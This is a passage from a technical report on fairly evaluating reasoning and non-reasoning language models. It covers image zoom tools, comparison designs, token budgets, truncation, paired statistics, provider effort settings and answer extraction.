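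On questions about several images, the models tended to describe each image and then reason from the descriptions. That works when a few words, such as "three blue globes", capture what matters. It is less useful for telling two similar faces apart, because the important differences are hard to put into words.

The benefit of reasoning also depends on the **model**. On logic and algorithm puzzles, larger models generally gained from answering step by step, while smaller ones often gained nothing or did worse. The smallest Qwen3.5 model's loss on PatternEval is consistent with this, as is the difference between the two InternVL models. But size can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 Nano gained 13.6 points on PatternEval and the larger GPT-5.5 gained only slightly more.

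The third factor is **training**. Jin and colleagues found that open multimodal reasoning models were only slightly better overall than the models they were built from. They suspect this is because developers trained the reasoning models mainly on mathematics problems, where answers are easy to check. By contrast, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking improved on many kinds of reasoning, with a 24.7% gain on algorithm puzzles. The researchers didn't retrain any models on a broader mix of problems, so their explanation is untested.

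The results of Tian and colleagues are compatible with those from VisRes Bench because the two studies measured different things. A model can gain three points early in its reasoning trace, lose two later, and still score higher than it does when answering directly. The models in both studies and in the Perceptual Observatory also date from 2025 or earlier. PatternEval covers newer models, and its 24 gains out of 25 are the best evidence here that thinking now usually helps on image questions. The size of those gains is uncertain because of how PatternEval selected its questions.

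### Reasoning that crops, zooms or redraws

A model can also be given a way to look again. According to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026), OpenAI's o3 popularised "thinking with images", in which the model uses image tools while it reasons. For the sales chart, this could work as follows:

1. In its trace, the model asks for the area around the 2025 bar.
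2. Software cuts out that area and enlarges it.
3. The visual encoder converts the enlarged crop into new visual tokens and adds them to the context.
4. The model continues reasoning with both the full chart and the crop in view.

Some systems let the model write code that transforms the image in other ways. Every operation takes time and adds tokens, so Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the tool in *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*. They converted the results of earlier tool calls into a fixed vocabulary of visual tokens and trained a model to generate such tokens itself, in effect redrawing the relevant part of the image inside its trace. This approach handled 1.7 to 3.6 times as many requests in a given time as tool calling did. But the model generates these tokens from its input, so they can't supply details the input lacked.

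In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a zoom must add new detail to help. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and collected 2,753 cases in which a model answered wrongly from the full image but correctly after a zoom. In one condition, the model first saw a copy with a seventeenth of the original's pixels, then a second view of the relevant area, cut from either that copy or the original.

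Enlarging the crop from the small copy fixed 47% to 73% of these failures, depending on the benchmark, although it added no information. Enlarging a random area fixed only 1% to 3%. An object that covered 9 visual tokens in the first view might cover about 256 after enlargement, which apparently let the model use details it had already received. But fixing 23% to 50% of the failures required pixels from the original image. When the first view kept a quarter of the pixels, that share fell to between 12% and 23%.

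Enlargement kept helping with objects up to 6 to 12 times the starting width and height. With text, it stopped helping at about 4 times, and larger versions did harm. When any amount of enlargement was allowed, it fixed 68% to 94% of the failures at the lowest resolution without more detail from the original image. In the remaining failures, the small copy had probably lost the necessary detail, so only the original could supply it.

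These figures describe zooming under favourable conditions. The researchers supplied the correct area, which a model would normally have to find for itself, and studied only failures that a zoom could fix. Zooming also turned some right answers into wrong ones.

Missing detail is a practical problem because commercial services often shrink large images before the model receives them. In an example from *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026), a car 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph of 8,000 × 6,000 pixels is only about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Claude. On 601 questions about small details in large photographs, two Claude and two Gemini models gained 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points in accuracy when they also received up to nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. A two-step zoom, in which the model first named the area it needed, used about 40% as many image tokens as the tiles.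 Its accuracy was about the same or slightly higher on Gemini and at most 2.5 points lower on Claude.

When the full photograph had apparently lost the detail, the Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of cases, and the Claude models did so in 5% to 9%. More reasoning could not have restored the missing pixels, but it might have made the answers more cautious. Vohra and Xu ran every model at low reasoning effort, so they didn't test this.

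A model trained with zoom tools may score higher without using what it sees in the crops. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* cites several studies in which most of the gain came from improvements in the model's own ability rather than from the crops. An evaluator can check this by sometimes replacing a crop with a random area of the same size. If accuracy stays the same, the crops probably didn't cause the gain.

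## How can reasoning and non-reasoning results be compared fairly?

Reasoning can raise a model's score in one test and lower it in another. In the study of hybrid models discussed earlier, Qwen3-8B had room for long replies and scored 93% on MATH-500 with thinking on and 83% with it off. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) limited both modes to 2,048 tokens in *The Coupling Tax*, and the same model scored 54.8% with thinking on and 68.4% with it off.

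Both results are correct. Thinking helps this model on these problems if it has room to finish, but it is a poor use of a small budget. Which test is fair depends on whether the tester needs to know how the model performs with room to finish or with a small budget.

### Four comparisons and what each one answers

| Comparison | What the tester holds equal | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
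|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The questions | Which product does better as users receive it? | Whether reasoning caused the difference |
| Matched-mode | Model, questions, tools and limits | Does reasoning help this model on this task? | Whether the gain is worth the cost |
| Equal-budget | Tokens, money or time | What is the best use of a fixed budget? | What each mode could do with more |
| Best-setting | The questions, with every system at its strongest setting | How well can each system do? | What a typical user gets |

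A **default comparison**, which tests each product at its default settings, suits a buyer who won't change them. It doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the products also differ in other ways, including their default effort levels.

A **matched-mode comparison** is the only one of the four that isolates the reasoning setting. It needs a model that can run both with and without reasoning, which rules out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Comparing low with high effort is a partial substitute, but it measures only the value of additional reasoning. Labels can also make two results look like a matched pair when they aren't. Artificial Analysis lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash once as "High" and once as "Non-reasoning", but it tests reasoning and non-reasoning entries under different conditions.

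The gain from turning on a model's reasoning is hard to compare between companies, because their reasoning settings have no common scale. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models both with instant answers and with light thinking. "Light" meant a cap of 1,024 reasoning tokens for Claude, an effort level for OpenAI's model, and an on-off setting for models served by Together AI.

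A **best-setting comparison** shows what a system can do when someone has tuned it. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses this method in its charts, showing each model at its highest-scoring effort level. The method slightly favours models with many settings. Suppose a model has five effort levels with the same true accuracy, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 3 points. The highest of the five scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average, while the score of a model with one setting won't be inflated this way. A tester can avoid this bias by choosing the setting on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

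### Equal tokens: the NoThinking study

The **equal-budget comparison** became prominent with *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025). The researchers mainly tested a 32-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that has no setting for turning reasoning off. To skip the reasoning trace, they started each reply with a prewritten thinking block, whose one sentence said in effect that the model had finished thinking, and let the model continue from there. They called this method NoThinking and tried it on seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and formal theorem proving.

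On one sample problem about logarithms, the ordinary reply used 6,099 tokens and the NoThinking reply used 373. The shorter reply still derives its result step by step, so the study compares a long exploratory trace with a short worked solution rather than a bare answer.

With no limit on length, NoThinking used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens than ordinary thinking. It did as well on the two theorem-proving benchmarks but worse on the other five when each method had one attempt.

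Ma and colleagues then gave both methods similar numbers of tokens. When a reply reached its limit, the software made the model give its final answer at once. On AMC 2023, a set of American competition problems, NoThinking scored 51.3% with about 700 tokens and ordinary thinking scored 28.9%. The ranking changed with the budget and with the number of attempts:

| Token budget | One attempt | Several attempts (pass@k) |
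|---|---|---|
| Below about 3,000 | NoThinking ahead, except on LiveCodeBench | NoThinking further ahead as k grows |
| About 3,500 | Thinking ahead | NoThinking ahead from k = 2 |
| No limit | Thinking ahead, except in theorem proving | NoThinking level at the largest k |

The comparison wasn't perfectly even. In the published examples, the prompt for ordinary thinking told the model to think carefully and reason step by step, while the NoThinking prompt asked for the answer "directly without any thinking process". The researchers also matched the two methods on average length rather than giving them the same token limit. They measured how many tokens NoThinking used on average and set the limit for ordinary thinking slightly below that. NoThinking could therefore exceed its average on hard problems and use fewer tokens on easy ones, but ordinary thinking always had to stop at its limit.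 On OlympiadBench, the lowest limits were 1,000 tokens for NoThinking and 800 for thinking.

### Most of the gap comes from unfinished traces

Nie and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer hybrid models, using the same limit for both modes. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems.

| Limit | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking replies that finished |
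|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 87.5% | 18.0% | 1.4% |
| 512 tokens | 93.1% | 56.9% | 37.4% |

They split the thinking score into two parts:

accuracy = F × a_finished + (1 − F) × a_cut

Here F is the share of replies that finish within the limit, and the other two terms are the accuracy of finished and interrupted replies. With a 512-token limit, finished replies were right 99.0% of the time and interrupted ones 31.8%, which gives 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%. If those two accuracies stayed the same, thinking mode would match non-thinking mode's 93.1% once about 91% of its replies finished. In practice, the two modes reached the same accuracy with a 2,048-token limit, where thinking used 744 tokens on average and non-thinking used 153.

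The 99.0% makes the model look better than it is, because the replies that finish early are mostly answers to easy problems. But the split does show that the model was running out of tokens, not reasoning badly.

A tight token limit can reverse the ranking of two models. At 512 tokens with thinking on, the larger and newer Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4%, far below the 8-billion-parameter model, because it wrote longer traces and finished only 0.7% of them. With thinking off, it scored 95.5%. Since a result at one equal budget may not hold at others, a tester should report results at several budgets, including one large enough for nearly all traces to finish.

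### Why pass@k promises more than a user gets

A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 10% of its attempts and the same wrong answer on 30%. Its pass@64 is 99.9%, but a majority vote over the 64 attempts will nearly always pick that wrong answer.

In theorem proving, a program can check each attempt, so pass@k is a realistic score. On the MiniF2F benchmark, NoThinking with repeated attempts and a proof checker scored 36.4%, while one attempt with a full trace scored 34.8%. The repeated NoThinking attempts used about a quarter as many tokens in total.

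Competition mathematics has no such checker, so Ma and colleagues also tried selecting one answer from each set of attempts. The table shows their results when they selected it by a vote in which more confident replies counted for more.

| Test (token limit) | pass@k, thinking → NoThinking | Selected answer, thinking → NoThinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (3,500) | 73.3% → 77.3% | 46.7% → 50.0% |
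| AIME 2025 (3,500) | 40.0% → 53.7% | 30.0% → 33.3% |
| AMC 2023 (2,400) | 92.5% → 95.0% | 77.5% → 85.0% |

Selection lowered every score. It also shrank NoThinking's lead on AIME 2025 from 13.7 points to 3.3, or one problem out of 30, but the lead grew on AMC 2023. The selection method matters too. When the researchers took the most confident reply on AIME 2024, NoThinking fell to 20% and ordinary thinking to 40%. A tester who wants to know what a user would receive should report the score of the selected answer, with pass@k as an upper limit.

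### A switch changes the prompt, a cap changes the amount

Even a matched-mode comparison can change more than the amount of reasoning. Qwen3's on-off switch also changes the prompt template, and gpt-oss's effort levels change the system prompt. Either change could affect the answer by itself. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also includes runs in which the model starts thinking and is stopped after a fixed number of tokens. These runs keep the weights and template the same and change only the length of the reasoning trace.

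They studied how models understand "some" and "or". Someone who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, although the sentence would still be true if they all did. People also often take "or" to mean "not both". The researchers asked models whether they would draw such conclusions about what a speaker believes. The table shows, in percentage points, how the share of these everyday readings changed in Qwen3-8B compared with thinking off.

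| Thinking allowed | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| Until the model stops | −28.2 | −36.4 |

A test that compared only thinking "on" and "off" would give the last row and miss that the everyday reading rises before it falls. A tester who allowed 128 tokens would conclude that thinking makes the model read "some" less literally, when full thinking makes it read the word more literally. The researchers found the same pattern when they interrupted finished traces at successive points. On a larger set of "some" questions, the everyday reading went from 36% with an empty trace to 52% after 128 tokens and 1% at the end.

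Caps can also affect results through Qwen3's standard stop message, which mentions limited time. Kou and colleagues tested for this by inserting only the closing marker. With a 1,024-token cap, the changes were −24.4 and −34.3, so the message made little difference at that cap.

Full thinking made the interpretation of "some", "or" or both more literal in 30 of 40 open models, and high effort did the same in GPT-5. Four open models became less literal, and thinking raised the everyday reading of "some" by 8.9 points in DeepSeek V4 Pro and 16.9 in V4 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less literal when the answer was yes or no, but slightly more literal when it had three options.

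Both readings are legitimate, so a model that only changes its interpretation can appear to gain or lose ability when it is scored on accuracy. Kou and colleagues saw both effects on one existing test. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at recognising the everyday meaning of such words fell from 100% to 65%, while its accuracy at recognising when the context cancels that meaning rose from 46% to 94%. A benchmark with only one of these question types would have been misleading, because it would have shown only the loss or only the gain.

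### Accuracy against cost and waiting time

An evaluator can compare models across a range of budgets with an accuracy-cost curve, which plots each setting of a model as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. One setting beats another outright if it is at least as accurate and costs no more. The settings that nothing beats outright form the Pareto frontier, and choosing among them depends on how much a right answer is worth. In the Rails test, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna at max effort solved 27% of runs for $29, while Claude Opus 5 at its default solved 25% for $591, so the Opus setting is off the frontier for those tasks.

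In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing the average cost, time and number of output tokens per task for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten test scores. The table shows some of the figures it highlighted.

| Model and setting | Index score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 56 | $1.78 | 6.4 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high) | 55 | $0.99 | 3.7 minutes |
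| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46 | Not highlighted | 1.6 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | 44 | $0.04 | Not highlighted |

Opus 4.8 scored highest, one point above GPT-5.5, but it cost 79 cents more and took 2.7 minutes longer per task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.5 at about a twenty-fifth of the cost. None of the three models with a published cost beats another on both score and cost.

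Cost per task is more informative than price per token because it accounts for how many tokens the model used. But it also depends on how each provider bills. Providers charge less for input they have recently processed and stored, so the same agent run can cost different amounts with different providers.

Waiting time needs to be measured separately, and the usual measure, time to first token, can mislead. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* distinguishes it from the time to the first answer token and the time to the complete response. If a model returns its trace, the first token is part of the trace. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens per second and needs 6,000 for the trace and 300 for the answer. The first token may arrive almost at once, but the user waits a minute for the answer to begin. With reasoning off, the complete answer would take three seconds. Published delays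 can also be partly estimated, since Artificial Analysis assumes 2,000 reasoning tokens for models it hasn't measured.

A method that reduces delay may not reduce cost. Ma and colleagues ran many NoThinking attempts in parallel on OlympiadBench and chose an answer by vote. This scored 55.8%, compared with 54.1% for one full reasoning trace, with a ninth of the delay. But each parallel attempt adds to the cost, and the paper reports a saving in total tokens only for theorem proving.

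### Why a token isn't a standard unit

Tokens are a convenient budget for comparing results from one model, but they work poorly across models because developers split text into tokens differently. The same sentence can be 100 tokens for one model and 120 for another. When Artificial Analysis measures speed, it converts all output to the tokens of one OpenAI tokenizer, although prices refer to each model's own tokens. The conversion doesn't correct for differences in model size.

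Hidden traces also make comparison harder, because outsiders have to trust the provider's token count. *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, published by Nous Research in mid-2025, found many of these counts unreliable. For Claude models, the reported count measured the rewritten trace rather than the original. For some other models, the reported count of reasoning tokens was higher than the number of tokens in the whole reply. Nous Research therefore relied mainly on the total output tokens billed.

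One study compared models on simple factual questions, mathematics problems and logic puzzles, with five attempts at each. Open models used roughly 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. The gap was widest on questions that need no reasoning, such as naming the capital of Australia, where Mistral's Magistral models used up to 10 times as many tokens as the closed models that used the fewest. On one competition problem about apple trees, an updated DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 268.

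That last model is open, so openness doesn't explain the pattern. Developers' priorities probably explain it, since companies that pay to run their own models have a reason to shorten traces. The sample was also tiny, with five factual questions and six mathematics problems, which the researchers chose partly because models could solve them within 30,000 tokens.

The figures and one of the conclusions are now out of date. Nous Research found that open models' longer replies often cancelled out their lower prices on simple questions, but a year later DeepSeek V4 Pro was by far the cheapest of the models in the table above, even at max effort. Models still differ greatly in token use. On OckBench, a benchmark that reports accuracy and tokens together, one commercial model needed more than twice as many tokens as another for similar accuracy.

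*Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such totals do not show why a model uses many tokens per right answer. The model may reason badly, hit the token limit or be wordy. These problems have different remedies, and only wordiness is a matter of style. The paper measures the three separately and adjusts its measure of wordiness for how much work each question requires.

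### The same 200 questions in both modes

Once the conditions are settled, a tester has to decide whether a difference could be due to chance. Suppose a model answers 200 questions once with thinking on and once with it off:

| | Right without thinking | Wrong without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with thinking** | 110 | 30 |
| **Wrong with thinking** | 12 | 48 |

It scores 70% with thinking (140 right) and 61% without (122 right), a gain of 9 points. If the tester treats the two runs as independent, the standard error of the gain is

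√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 200) ≈ 4.7 points

The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from −0.3 to 18.3 and includes zero.

But the runs aren't independent, because both used the same questions, and a question that is hard in one mode is usually hard in the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the difference on each question first. It is +1 on 30 questions, −1 on 12 and 0 on the other 158. The standard error is then

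√((30 + 12) / 200 − 0.09²) / √200 ≈ 3.2 points

The interval now runs from 2.8 to 15.2, so the same answers that looked inconclusive are good evidence of a gain. Only the 42 questions on which the modes disagree help determine which mode is better. If thinking made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur less than 1% of the time.

Readers can't do this calculation from two published percentages. They need the result for each question, or at least the two counts of disagreement. Without them, the wider interval is the safe one to use.

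The usual 5% threshold also fails when a tester compares many settings. Five effort levels make ten pairs. If the tests were independent and effort made no difference, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models and corrects for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of pairs, which here gives 0.5%.

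### What repeated answers add

A model that answers the same question twice may be right once and wrong once. Some of the uncertainty in the 9-point gain comes from this randomness, and some from the choice of questions. Repeated answers reduce only the first part. In Miller's formula, the variance of a paired difference is

(ω² + σ²_on / K_on + σ²_off / K_off) / n

Here n is the number of questions, ω² is how much the true gain varies between questions, each σ² is the randomness of answers in one mode, and each K is the number of answers per question in that mode.

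Suppose randomness accounts for two thirds of the variance in the example. Five answers per question in each mode would then cut the standard error from 3.2 points to 2.2. Reducing it below 1.8 would take more questions, however many times each one is repeated. K can also differ between modes in the formula, so a tester with a limited budget can repeat the cheaper non-thinking answers more often than the thinking ones.

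Randomness in the answers could plausibly account for two thirds of the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this randomness usually outweighed the effect of the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result if the tester used one answer per problem and compared only the overall scores. Comparing the models problem by problem reduced that to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per problem reduced it to between 2 and 4.

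The tester has to average the scores on repeated answers to each question before computing the standard error. Treating five answers to each of 200 questions as 1,000 independent results makes the confidence interval too narrow. Related questions cause the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

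Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, even though it looks cheaper than repeating each question. Doing so changes the model's behaviour, and it can turn a question the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right. In one of Miller's examples, with true-or-false questions, lowering the temperature triples the part of the variance that repeats can't reduce.

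## How do evaluations end up testing the wrong variant?

Careful statistics don't help if the test runs on the wrong model. Mistral's Magistral models wrote a reasoning trace before every answer. According to UK AISI, Mistral retired them in 2026 and now redirects requests for them to Medium 3.5 and Small 4, which answer directly by default. An old test script for Magistral could therefore run without an error and report a plausible score, but for a different model and probably with reasoning off. The tester could spot the mistake by checking the number of reasoning tokens, which would drop to zero.

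### Default settings aren't equal settings

If a tester doesn't choose an effort level, each provider applies its own. These are some of the defaults that UK AISI listed in November 2026:

| Model | Default effort |
|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | None |
| Grok 4.3 | Low |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium |
| Claude Opus 5 | High |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | High |
| Grok 4.5 | High |
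| Kimi K3 | Max |

A test that leaves every model at its default setting could compare Mistral Medium 3.5 without reasoning to Kimi K3 at maximum reasoning. This is a valid comparison of defaults, but a reader who sees only the two names may think it compares what the models can do.

Default effort levels also change between versions of one model. A tester who upgrades from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting the effort also moves from high to medium. On *Argo-Bench*, Opus 5.5 scored 5.9 points lower at medium than at high, so the lower default could hide an improvement of about that size. Grok's default rose from low in version 4.3 to high in 4.5, so some of any gain between those versions may come from the extra reasoning. A jump in tokens or cost per question is a sign that the effort level has changed. Setting the effort explicitly prevents an unintended change, as long as the provider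 applies the requested level.

### A request for "none" may change nothing

Providers don't always apply the reasoning setting a tester requests. Depending on the model, a request for no reasoning can produce an error, a low reasoning setting or ordinary reasoning. An error is the least harmful because the tester can't miss it.

With open models, the result also depends on which company runs them. Suppose a tester uses Inspect to request "none" from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a hybrid model that reasons by default:

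| Service | What Inspect sends | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | An instruction to disable thinking | Direct answers |
| Fireworks | "none" | Direct answers |
| Together | Nothing, because "none" isn't a valid effort level there | The model goes on reasoning |

Together has a separate on-off switch for hybrid models, which the tester has to use instead. Inspect also leaves the value out for Groq, Ollama, SageMaker and SambaNova. The effort option may do nothing when a tester runs an open model with the program vLLM. Qwen3's switch, for example, is part of its prompt template, so the tester has to set it there.

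A matched-mode test on Together could therefore run the same reasoning mode twice and appear to show that reasoning makes no difference. The token counts would again reveal the error, because both runs would include reasoning tokens.

### Six effort labels, one setting

Inspect accepts six effort levels besides "none", but few models have that many. The table shows what each request becomes for five models.

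| Requested | Mistral Medium 3.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | High | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Low | High | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| High | High | High | High | High | High |
| Extra-high | High | Max | High | Extra-high | Extra-high |
| Max | High | Max | High | Extra-high | Max |

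Inspect makes most of these substitutions, but DeepSeek makes one. V4 Pro accepts requests for low effort, but DeepSeek's servers currently run them at high effort. UK AISI reports that DeepSeek plans to change this, so the same script could later produce different results.

A tester who runs Mistral Medium 3.5 at all six effort levels is repeating the same test six times, so any trend in the scores is due to chance. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, similar scores from low to high might look like evidence that reasoning doesn't help, when the setting never changed. Testers can catch this by comparing the average number of reasoning tokens at each level. If two levels use about the same number, the tester should look up whether the software translates both to the same setting, because a model can also respond weakly to a real change in effort.

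Labels are just as unreliable when software converts them into token budgets. In the agent study by Kapoor and colleagues, "high" reasoning for Claude meant 4,096 tokens. Inspect gives the same Claude models 16,000 tokens for "high" and 4,096 for "low". OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, makes the budget depend on the reply limit for models that need one:

budget = reply limit × ratio (at least 1,024 tokens and at most 128,000)

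The reasoning budget is 20% of the reply limit at low effort, 50% at medium and 80% at high. High effort with a 4,000-token reply limit therefore allows 3,200 tokens for reasoning, while low effort with a 32,000-token limit allows 6,400, twice as many.

OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 on also have a "pro" mode, which does more work on each request and is set separately from the effort level. "GPT-5.6 Sol (high)" could therefore refer to the model with pro mode on or off.

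### Reasoning can disable the temperature setting

Many test scripts set the temperature to 0 to make answers more repeatable. OpenAI's interface rejects this setting when GPT-6 Sol reasons at its default effort. It also rejects top_p, which restricts the model to its most probable tokens, and logprobs, which returns the tokens' probabilities. Inspect drops all three with a warning and continues the run, but it sends them if the tester turns reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra rejects them at every effort level.

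So a tester who asks for temperature 0 in both modes of GPT-6 Sol may get it only for the direct answers. The two runs then differ in temperature as well as reasoning. One sign of this is that repeated answers are almost identical in one mode but vary in the other. Leaving the temperature unset in both modes avoids the mismatch. No similar fix exists for tests that need token probabilities, such as those that measure how strongly a model prefers each option in a multiple-choice question.

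### Are Artificial Analysis's different conditions fair?

Artificial Analysis deliberately uses different settings for the two groups. Non-reasoning models get temperature 0 and at most 16,384 output tokens, while reasoning models get temperature 0.6 or the developer's recommended temperature, and the longest output the developer allows. Long reasoning traces need the higher limit, and using the recommended temperature tests the model under conditions close to those it was built for. Someone choosing a product would probably want both the higher limit and the recommended temperature.

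The lower limit for non-reasoning models is harder to defend. A limit has no effect on a reply that ends before reaching it, so a model that usually writes 500 tokens would still write 500 if it were allowed 64,000. A low limit affects models that work through hard problems in the visible answer, such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and models that get stuck repeating themselves. It saves money when a model is repeating itself, but it can also cut off a model that would have reached the correct answer.

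Conditions also vary among the reasoning models because each has its own maximum output. The fairest test of a hybrid model would use the same temperature and the same generous output limit in both modes, and its results would include how many replies reached the limit.

Models used as graders have reasoning settings too. In one of its tests of office work, Artificial Analysis uses Claude Opus 5 at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol at medium and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high to compare pairs of submissions. It publishes these settings, which matters because changing how much a grader reasons could change the scores even if the tested models stayed the same.

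### Unfinished traces count as wrong answers

Reusing a limit from an older test is a common way to penalise a reasoning model by accident. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book by the engineer Luv Verma, warns that a limit copied from a direct-answer test can stop a reasoning model before it answers, so its lower score looks like a lack of ability.

In a later book, *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured how much the token limit can matter. Qwen3-8B answered the GSM8K problems several times, with the same prompts and grading but different limits.

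| Token limit | Replies cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

In the study by Nie and colleagues, the same model scored 87.5% with a 256-token limit and thinking off, 36 points higher than here, perhaps because different prompts led to solutions of different lengths. So a limit that works in one test may be too tight in another, even with the same model and questions. Verma advises raising the limit on a separate sample of questions until almost no replies are cut off and the score stops rising.

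Harder questions need a higher token limit. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight models with a limit of 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, the limit cut off fewer than 1% of each model's replies. On AIME, it cut off 6.8% to 11.4% of replies from the four reasoning models and 0.3% to 6.8% from the four others. On GPQA Diamond, however, one 8-billion-parameter model ran out of tokens more often with reasoning off (2.3% of replies) than with it on (0.2%), so a tester should check both modes.

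A higher token limit lets a model finish a derivation that was cut off, but some traces would exceed any limit because the model is repeating itself. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) therefore checks for loops as well as counting traces that reach 32,000 tokens without a closing marker.

Scoring a cut-off reply as wrong is defensible, since a user would also get no answer. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, scored 17 replies this way because they reached its limit. But the score then depends on the limit as well as the model, and the limit may need to change as models do. In November 2025, the research group Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold on FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, because more and more models were exceeding it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, each model could then use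 a million tokens per problem, counting input and output, and the software required it to submit an answer once it had used 660,000.

Technical failures can have the same effect as truncation. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on 48 of its hardest problems in July 2025, connection errors affected eight of them, and such errors generally counted as incorrect answers. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved the eight affected problems, it would have scored 19%. Artificial Analysis instead retries a failed request up to 30 times and doesn't publish results that persistent failures have distorted.

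### What a 10% truncation rate does to a score

Suppose a model in thinking mode would answer 160 of 200 questions (80%) correctly if every reply finished. The token limit cuts off 20 replies (10%), and the grader marks them all wrong. How far the score falls below 80% depends on how many of those 20 replies would have been correct.

| Cut-off replies that would have been right | Measured score | Points lost |
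|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 80% | 0 |
| 8 of 20 | 76% | 4 |
| 16 of 20 | 72% | 8 |
| 20 of 20 | 70% | 10 |

The loss in accuracy is the truncation rate multiplied by the accuracy the truncated replies would have had if completed. If the questions behind those replies were as easy as the rest, that accuracy would be 80% and the loss would be 8 points. But long traces tend to come from hard questions, so a smaller loss, such as 4 points, is more likely.

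Even this can change the result of a comparison. If the same model scores 75% with thinking off and all those replies finish, thinking is really 5 points better. A loss of 4 points would shrink its measured lead to 1 point, and a loss of 8 would put it 3 points behind.

Leaving the cut-off replies out of the calculation makes the score too high instead. In the second row, 152 of the model's 180 finished replies were right, or 84%, which is higher than its true 80% because the excluded questions were harder than average.

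ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports an extreme case of this problem. At high effort, OpenAI's o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, or about 30. Its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, depending on the 63 it didn't answer. Earlier answers were more often correct, and weaker settings also tended to fail on the puzzles o3 left unanswered. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard.

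### Taking the answer from the trace

A grader also needs a rule for finding the answer in a reply. Verma graded the same saved Qwen3-8B replies to GSM8K with three such rules. Taking the last number gave a score of 90.4%, taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.9%, and a looser search for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%.

Reasoning traces make this harder because they contain many intermediate results. In the greatest-common-divisor problem from the first section, the trace contains the remainders 147, 21 and 0, in that order, and the right answer is 21. Suppose the token limit cuts off the trace and the grader takes the last number it finds. If the trace stops after the first division, the grader reads 147 and marks it wrong. If it stops after the second, the grader reads 21 and marks it right, though the model hasn't finished. If it stops after the third, the grader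 reads 0 and marks it wrong.

Something like this probably happened in another of Verma's tests. With thinking on and a limit of 256 tokens, every reply from Qwen3-8B was cut off, and the average answer was zero tokens long. The model still scored 8.4%. Since there were no answers to grade, the grader must have found correct numbers in unfinished traces.

Testers can avoid this problem by grading only the text after the closing marker. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* does this and doesn't try to extract code from a trace that never closed. The tester also has to make sure the software can tell the reasoning from the answer. vLLM, for example, needs the right parser for each model family. A score above zero among replies that never reached an answer is a clear sign of a fault, and so is a log that shows thousands of words of deliberation as the final answer.

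### The two versions of o3

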